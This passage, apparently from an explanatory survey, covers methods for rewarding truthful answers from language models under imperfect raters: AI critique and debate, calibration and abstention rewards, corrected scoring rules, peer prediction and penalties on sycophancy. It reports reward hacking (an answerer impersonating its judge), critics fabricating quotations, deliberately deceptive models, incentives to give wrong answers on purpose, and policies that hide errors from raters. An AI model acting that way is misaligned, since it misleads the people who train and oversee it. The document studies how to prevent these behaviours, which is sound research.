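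Companies already use such critiques in daily work. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) describes an AI reviewer that examines every code change inside OpenAI. It works much better with access to the whole code base than with the change alone. Over 80% of developers' reactions to its comments are positive, but those reactions are themselves preferences, and Trębacz warns that developers may come to rely on the reviewer too much.

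### Debate between two models

Debate gives the critic an incentive too. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two equally capable AI systems argue over an answer before a judge in a zero-sum game. Their central claim is that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. A liar has to defend every part of a false story, while the opponent needs to expose only one fault, and training rewards the opponent for finding it.

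*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large change to a computer program. A reviewer says one function returns a wrong value. The programmer who wrote it traces the calculation and defends it, and the reviewer disputes one step, which calls a shared library. The programmer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge can now settle the argument by checking the version number, without understanding the rest of the program.

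To pass the incentive test, the critic must succeed more often against false answers than against true ones. If it persuades the judge to reject 60% of false answers and 20% of true ones, a false answer receives an average reward of 0.4 and a true one 0.8. If the critic can't find a flaw and its vague objections succeed 20% of the time against either kind, both receive 0.8 and the incentive to answer truthfully disappears.

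A dishonest debater can make a flaw too hard to find by splitting an easy question into many difficult claims, at least one of which is false. The honest opponent may know that something is wrong without being able to say where. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose without prompting in an earlier experiment.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of debate to deal with flaws that neither model can find. One model, the prover, breaks its argument into claims. The other, the estimator, only has to estimate the probability that each claim is true. The prover must then challenge one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If the prover has hidden a flaw so well that even the prover cannot find it, the estimator can give many claims low probabilities, and the prover has no mistake to point to. They prove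 that an honest estimator can win on average with computing effort comparable to the prover's.

The drawback of this protection is that an honest prover is sure of winning only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its claims do not greatly change the conclusion. If a conclusion depends on 100 independent steps, it is about 90% likely when each step is 99.9% likely to be right, but only 37% likely when each is 99% likely. Such an argument can lose even when it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their method cannot distinguish an unstable correct argument from an unstable false one. The first version of their paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and they corrected the error in July 2026.

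### Does debate work in practice?

In early experiments, debate tended to help when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, and to help less when the judge could see everything.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of debate on training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A Gemini model answered hard competition mathematics problems, and a weaker Gemini model judged the solutions without an answer key. In the debate version, the model that answered the problems also wrote a critique of each solution. The answerer's reward was the share of eight judge votes in its favor, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

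Without a critic, the answerer soon learned to exploit the judge. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained comments impersonating the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer and the answerer kept its gains. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% for training on checked answers, so debate closed 45% of the gap between the first and last figures. The lasting accuracy matters more than the two-point increase in the peak, because developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

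In preliminary runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, though they also restrict honest explanations of subtle errors. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because training rewarded it for opposing them. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution, and letting the answerer reply helped.

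In the same study, the answerer learned to exploit the judge even faster when the judge chose between two solutions shown together than when it scored a single solution. Showing the judge a rival answer is therefore no substitute for showing it what is wrong with the first. All of these results come from mathematics, where an error in a step is relatively easy to confirm, so they may not extend to advice or disputed facts.

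Debate has also made people's judgments more accurate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts about little-known scientific and technical developments and made sure that about half began with a false belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite answers. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, but was only about 50% after they listened to a single AI adviser that might be arguing for either side. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

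Debate shifted these people's judgments from favoring the false answer on average to modestly favoring the true one. More than four in ten judgments still favored the false answer, and on some questions most of them may have. Format also matters, since accuracy did not improve when Jain and colleagues showed raters two opposing AI arguments about each sentence without replies.

### Choosing an aid

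If events will later show whether an answer was true, as with a purchase, a repair or a forecast, it is best to ask for the rating afterwards. Where that takes too long, developers can simulate the outcome, but they should check the simulator against real outcomes on a sample of cases. They should also show the rater what the rejected options would have led to, because otherwise the answerer can misdescribe those options without the rater noticing.

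If someone can check the answer now with extra work, the first step should be to give the rater the source. An AI judge needs the relevant passages, together with an expert's answer if only one answer can be right. Human raters need the quotations without the assistant's verdict. For long answers or programs, one independent critique adds little work. Developers can first use questions with known answers to test whether the critic spots errors that the judge misses. Some of these checks should go to random cases, not just those where the rater is unsure, because a rater who is confidently wrong does the most damage to the incentive for truthful answers.

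If neither route is available, the remaining option is debate, which requires a dispute that can be narrowed to something the rater can check. If one model in a debate about the village church quotes the parish history, a rater who cannot verify the quotation learns nothing about the date. Developers would do better to leave such a pair out of the training data than to reward whichever date sounds more likely.

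## Paying by a rule other than preference

Better evidence can lead raters to prefer truthful answers more often, but the reward still depends on what they prefer. Developers can also change the rule that computes the reward. If they have an answer key, they can apply a proper scoring rule. Otherwise, they can correct for the rater's error rates, compare several models' answers, or adjust the preference reward for a known fault.

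### Rewarding correct answers and honest confidence

The simplest reward on a question with an answer key is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Beyond Binary Rewards* adds the Brier penalty. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not.

The two parts might seem to conflict, because an answerer could write something obviously wrong, state zero confidence and avoid the penalty entirely. It would gain nothing by this. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the best confidence to state is p, and the penalty then averages p(1 − p). The average reward is

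p − p(1 − p) = p²,

which rises with p. An answerer that is 70% sure averages 0.49 by giving its best answer with honest confidence, and a deliberate error earns 0.

A heavier penalty can make the reward encourage deliberate errors, a problem that Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) study in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. If the penalty counts double, the average reward is p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is below one half. An answerer that is 40% sure would then do better to give an answer it knows is wrong. Tan and colleagues prove that the Brier penalty is safe only up to a weight of 1. A logarithmic penalty is unsafe at any weight because it has no upper limit. In training on ordinary question sets, they found deliberate errors, but only under rewards that are unsafe according to their theory.

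*Beyond Binary Rewards* tested its reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. Each training question required two passages of text, and the researchers removed one or both passages from two-thirds of the questions. The table also shows results on six other sets of questions. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and how often it was right.

| Reward | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error | Accuracy, other questions | Calibration error |
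|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The penalty nearly eliminated miscalibration on similar questions and lowered accuracy by less than one point. On other questions, the model's confidence was still off by 21 points on average, so the benefit of a sound incentive in training did not fully transfer to them. Researchers continue to build on this reward. For instance, *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning.

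Developers can choose whether to penalize overconfidence or underconfidence more. Under the Brier penalty, an answerer that is 50% sure loses 0.04 more on average by stating 30% or 70% than by stating 50%. Under one of the alternatives that Tan and colleagues tested, it loses 0.03 more by stating 30% and 0.06 more by stating 70%. Honesty is optimal under both rules, but a model that cannot calibrate itself perfectly will tend toward the error with the smaller penalty.

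### Rewarding "I don't know"

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. Tan and colleagues relate this to a quiz proposed by Kalai and colleagues, in which a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). Answering raises a model's expected score only if the model is more than t sure. If t is 0.75, for example, a wrong answer loses 3 points.

Stating a confidence of 70% is like agreeing to answer in every quiz with a threshold below 0.7 and to decline in the rest. If the threshold t is drawn at random with probability density proportional to 1 − t, so that low thresholds are more likely, the average score is exactly the reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards*.

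Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, use a single confidence threshold. A correct answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1, so answering has a higher expected reward than declining only when the model's chance of being correct is above 50%. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on one set of factual questions and tested it on four, with retrieved documents in the prompt. The table shows the averages.

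| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Preference reward | 42.9% | 49.6% | 7.5% |
| 1 if correct, −1 otherwise | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| 1 if correct, 0 for declining, −1 if wrong | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Compared with the two-way reward in the third row, the three-way reward prevented about four wrong answers for every correct answer it lost. This is a good trade if a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good. On very hard questions, where almost no method produced a correct answer, the model declined to answer 84.5% of the time.

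The model also declined more often when declining earned a higher reward. On the original question set, Wei and colleagues tried rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which put the break-even confidence for answering at 25%, 50% and 75%. The model declined 15%, 24% and 34% of the questions. They conclude that 0 works best, but they judged this by correct answers minus wrong ones, which is what the model is trained to maximize when declining earns 0.

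Under the three-way reward, an answerer should answer whether its confidence is 51% or 99%, so it has no reason to distinguish between the two. Like the Brier reward, the three-way reward requires an answer key for every training question.

Occasional checks can be enough to remove the incentive to lie in some kinds of report. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, consider students who report their own scores on a home exam, some of whom the teacher can retest. In one version of their scheme, any student can take a grade of 0.5 without a check. The teacher checks a higher report r with probability (r − 0.5)/r and gives a grade of zero if it is false. A student who falsely reports 0.8 has a 37.5% chance of being checked, so the expected grade is 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5, the same as the guaranteed grade. Students therefore never gain by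 lying, whatever the others do, although those who scored below 0.5 get a higher grade than they earned. The calculation assumes that a retest reveals the exact score. One marked answer gives much less information about a language model's ability, and Meir and colleagues find that truthful reporting is much harder to achieve when checks are noisy.

### Correcting for a rater's errors

*Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) shows how developers who have only a fallible rater's verdicts can still recover a proper score, provided they know how often the rater is wrong.

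Take a claim that is either true or false, and an answerer that states a probability r that it is true. Let t be the chance that the rater calls a true claim true, and f the chance that the rater calls a false claim true. The rater's error rates are therefore 1 − t and f. Write S₁ for the proper score of r if the claim is true, and S₀ for its score if the claim is false. The developers need two payments, X for when the rater says "true" and Y for when the rater says "false", that average out to the proper score in both cases:

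t × X + (1 − t) × Y = S₁

f × X + (1 − f) × Y = S₀

Solving these equations gives

X = ((1 − f) × S₁ − (1 − t) × S₀) / (t − f)

Y = (t × S₀ − f × S₁) / (t − f).

Suppose the rater recognizes 70% of true claims (t = 0.7) and wrongly accepts 10% of false ones (f = 0.1). If the answerer is 70% sure that a claim is true, it expects the rater to say "true" with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.52. The table compares the corrected payments with a plain Brier score that treats the rater's verdict as the truth.

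| Stated probability | Corrected payment if the rater says "true" | If the rater says "false" | Average corrected payment | Average plain score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.758 | 0.750 |
| 0.70 | 1.11 | 0.44 | 0.790 | 0.718 |
| 1.00 | 1.50 | −0.17 | 0.700 | 0.520 |

On average, the plain score is highest when the answerer reports 0.52, its forecast of the verdict, while the corrected payment is highest when it reports 0.70, its actual belief. The corrected payment's averages equal those of a Brier score computed from the truth.

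Proxy scoring rules apply an ordinary proper score to an unbiased substitute for the truth, one that is neither too high nor too low on average. If an independent estimate averages 0.7 in cases like this one, the answerer does best by stating 0.7, because the estimate's random errors lower the average score equally for every report. The rater's raw verdict averages 0.52, so it is biased. Liu and Chen's method uses the biased verdict and corrects the payments for that bias.

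The correction adds more noise to training when the rater is less accurate. With t at 0.55 and f at 0.45, the reward for claiming certainty is either 5.5 or −4.5, depending on a verdict barely better than a coin toss. The average reward is still right, but developers need many more verdicts for the noise to cancel. If t equals f, as with the rater who guesses the age of the village church, the formula divides by zero and no correction exists.

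A more serious weakness is that the error rates must be correct for every kind of question the answerer can recognize. Suppose a rater has t = 0.8 and f = 0.2 overall, but is wrong 90% of the time about a popular misconception. Under the plain score, an answerer that is certain of the truth about it would average 0.1 by telling the truth and 0.9 by lying. Correcting for the overall rates would change these averages to −0.17 and 1.17, respectively, increasing the advantage of lying by two-thirds.

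Training the answerer also changes the judge's error rates. In Zhou's math experiment, the judge at first accepted 96.4% of correct answers and 65.1% of wrong ones. A correction using those rates would give correct answers an average reward of 1 and wrong answers an average of 0. Once the answerer had learned to write convincing errors, the judge accepted 90.6% of wrong answers, and the same correction would have given them an average reward of 0.81. Developers would have to keep remeasuring the rates during training.

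### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

Peer prediction rewards an answer for the information it gives about other answers to the same question. It needs neither an answer key nor known error rates. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* applies this idea to language models.

Several models, the participants, answer a question independently. Another model, the expert, estimates how likely one participant (the target) was to give the answer it gave. It makes this estimate twice, once without and once with the answer of another participant (the source). The source's reward is

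ln P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − ln P(target's answer).

The method repeats this for every pair of participants and every expert. In practice, the expert's prompt describes two students, Alice and Bob, and shows how each answered three earlier questions. It then shows Alice's answer to a new question, and the researchers record the probability the expert assigns to Bob's actual answer.

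Suppose a yes-or-no question is equally likely to have either answer, and each participant's private view is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, two honest participants agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. When the source and target agree, an expert who knows this raises its probability for the target's answer from 0.5 to 0.68, which earns the source 0.31. When they disagree, the source earns −0.45. An honest source therefore averages 0.07, while one that reports the opposite of its view matches the target only 32% of the time and averages −0.21.

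The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, favoring the one with the higher peer prediction score. The expert used for scoring was a model with 135 million parameters, about one-sixtieth the size of the model being trained. This second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the verdicts of an AI judge with 7 billion parameters.

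They also measured how well different scores separated honest models from copies instructed to deceive. AI judges did worse than chance when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times the expert's size, and it generally worked better as the size gap grew. The researchers attribute this to a weak expert's heavy dependence on the source, since it cannot work out the answer alone. An honest source therefore helps it a great deal, and a deceptive one does more damage.

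Other results are less encouraging. The correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion, whereas the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge had a correlation of 0.24. Correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low, but a negative one means that wrong answers scored higher on average. Peer scores also tracked accuracy much better in mathematics (a correlation of 0.80 across topics) than in general knowledge (−0.56), so they were least reliable on factual questions, where a better reward would be especially useful.

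### What a truthful equilibrium guarantees

The main theorem in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* is that honesty is an equilibrium. Each participant does best by answering honestly if all the others do, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher average reward.

This is weaker than a guarantee that honesty is best whatever the others do. If both participants in the example always report the opposite of their views, they still agree 68% of the time. An expert who has learned their habits predicts just as well as before, and each participant again averages 0.07. If only one switched to honesty, it would average −0.21, so training that started near this arrangement would keep the models lying. Liu and Chen note that, in experiments with an earlier peer prediction method, people settled into untruthful equilibria more often than the truthful one.

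The researchers saw a similar problem when they grouped four copies of a model, some honest and some deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the honest copies scored higher when only one copy was deceptive, but the deceptive copies scored higher when there were two or three of them. With a much smaller expert, the honest copies still scored higher when the group was evenly split, but results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

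The theorem also assumes a shared prior, meaning that all participants and experts agree on how likely every combination of answers is. A second theorem relaxes this assumption for large groups drawn from the same population. For example, a question might have four options, with two agents' probabilities for the same answer differing by a factor of up to 2.7 and a similar amount of variation within each agent's beliefs. The theorem then requires about 1,500 participants and as many experts to ensure with 95% probability that nobody can gain more than 0.1 by lying. Smaller groups may be enough in practice, but the training experiment used only four participants and one expert.

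Liu and Chen obtained a stronger guarantee by combining peer reports with their correction for errors. Their scheme estimates the peers' error rates from how often the peers agree. Suppose 70% of a large set of claims are true, and each peer recognizes 70% of true claims and accepts 10% of false ones. One peer will call a claim true 52% of the time, two will both do so 34.6%, and three will all do so 24.0%. These three figures are enough to recover the error rates, as long as the developers know whether most of the claims are true. They need to know this because mostly true claims with honest peers can produce the same figures as mostly false claims with peers who reverse their answers.

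With enough claims and peers, a participant earns the most by reporting honestly even if every peer lies, because the lying shows up in the estimated error rates and the correction reverses its effect. If the peers' reports contain no information, everyone receives zero. The guarantee assumes that each participant uses the same reporting strategy on all its claims, so it does not cover a participant that lies only about certain topics.

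### Errors that the peers share

Both schemes depend on peers making unrelated mistakes. If three peers always make the same mistakes, they agree every time. A version of Liu and Chen's method that works without data on how many claims are true would estimate these peers' error rate as zero.

In peer prediction, shared errors can reward a model for repeating something it knows is false. Suppose the other participants' answers match the truth 68% of the time, but match a claim that is common in their training text 95% of the time. To an expert who knows these rates, a source that reports the truth is worth 0.07 on average, and one that reports the common claim is worth 0.49. The equilibrium theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes each participant has a single private answer to report or distort, while a language model may know both the truth and what other models are likely to say.

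The risk is realistic, since Hossain and colleagues found that judges from three companies made the same mistake far more often than they would have if their errors were unrelated. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* also tested participants from different model families and found that peer prediction still separated honest from deceptive answers. Most of the deceptive models were following instructions to deceive, but one had learned through preference training to mislead people. The honest models had neither those instructions nor that training, so the falsehoods may not resemble errors that all the models learned from similar text.

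### The smallest penalty on agreement

Developers can also keep the preference reward and subtract its known bias. Shapira and colleagues, who traced sycophancy to raters' preference for agreeable answers, derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs.

For each prompt in which the user holds a false belief, let m₁ be the average of exp(tilt × score) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ the same average over its corrections. Ordinary training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀. Subtracting a penalty λ from the score of every agreeing answer multiplies those odds by exp(−tilt × λ). The two effects cancel when

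λ = ln(m₁/m₀) / tilt.

If this quantity is negative, training already reduces agreement and the penalty is zero. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among trained models that agree no more often than the starting model, this penalty produces the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced. The penalty therefore preserves as much as possible of what training otherwise teaches.

If every agreeing answer scores 0.85 more than every correction, the penalty is 0.85 at any tilt. When scores vary, a penalty can be necessary even if corrections score higher on average. If the false answers agree with the user in the earlier example of one true answer and ten false ones, m₁/m₀ is 1.35 at a tilt of 1, so the penalty is ln(1.35) = 0.30.

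The method requires knowing which users' beliefs are false. Otherwise, the penalty would also discourage agreement with users who are right. It also requires detecting agreement, which is difficult when an answer only hints at it or leaves out the evidence against the user's belief. The model being trained could learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

Even with perfect information, the penalty only preserves the starting model's behavior, so a model that agreed with false beliefs 20% of the time before training will still do so afterwards. With the constant gap of 0.85, agreement and correction receive the same reward after the penalty, so the reward still does not favor the truth. A developer who knows which beliefs are false could use a larger penalty, but this would move the model further from the ordinary result. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman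 in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. Neither study tested whether the smallest penalty preserves more of the model's other abilities than a cruder one.

### Learning a reward from what the rater believed

In the CUDA example, a silent log could result from a harmless stop, worth 1, or a hidden failure, worth −5. Ordinary reward learning assigns both events −2, the trusting rater's estimate. If developers know that the rater considered the two equally likely, they can instead look for separate values that average −2.

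Lang and colleagues tried this in the four cases where they had shown the plain method fails. They gave the learning algorithm the simulated rater's exact beliefs and computed the best policy for the reward it learned.

| Case | Plain method | Method that models the rater's beliefs | Truly best |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, trusting rater | Installs, hides errors | Installs, hides errors | Installs, shows errors |
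| CUDA, suspicious rater | Installs, shows errors | Stops after the drivers | Stops after the drivers |
| NumPy, rater thinks silence means success | Skips NumPy | Installs with the normal log | Installs with the normal log |
| NumPy, rater thinks silence means NumPy was skipped | Installs with a long log | Installs with the normal log | Installs with the normal log |

The new method found the best policy in three of the four cases, but Lang and colleagues attribute its success with the suspicious rater to luck. In both CUDA cases, the rater's choices are not enough to determine the true values. A successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so the choices can determine only the average value of the two kinds of success. A reward that greatly overvalues success with errors hidden fits the choices equally well if it undervalues success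 with errors visible by enough to keep that average the same. Training on such a reward would teach the assistant to hide errors.

Lang and colleagues show that two sets of values are indistinguishable exactly when the difference between them, averaged under the rater's beliefs, is the same constant for everything the rater might see. In the NumPy cases, such sets can differ only by a constant, because the value of a sequence must be the sum of the values of its steps. When only a constant remains unknown, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the learned values. If more than that is unknown, a reward that fits every choice can lead to a policy even worse than the plain method's.

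Real people's beliefs are much harder to specify than a simulated rater's. They differ from person to person, and nobody has a probability in mind for every possible sequence of events. Lang and colleagues suggest modeling only people's expectations about the features they care about, such as whether the program works.

Even after the training system has learned to score a hidden failure at −5, it can apply that penalty only if it detects failures the rater could not see. For a software assistant, developers can record every command and error message, but for a question of fact, the hidden information is the correct answer.

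### What each rule needs

In the village church example, a proper score requires someone to look up the date, after which the rater's opinion no longer matters. A surrogate score cannot help, because the rater picks "1740s" equally often whichever date is true. Peer prediction can reward the right date if several models have read the parish history independently. If only one has, its answer does not help predict the others' guesses, and it gets no reward for knowing the date. A model of the rater's beliefs would explain why the rater prefers "1740s", but it would not show when the church was built.

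The rules also differ in how much checking they require. Training on a proper score requires a known answer to every question used. Developers can measure a rater's error rates on a sample, but they need a separate sample for each kind of question on which the rater's accuracy differs, and new samples as the answerer changes. Peer prediction can be run without known answers, but developers need them to check whether peers who agree share an error. A model of the rater needs similar tests, because a wrong guess about what raters believed may fit their choices as well as the right one.
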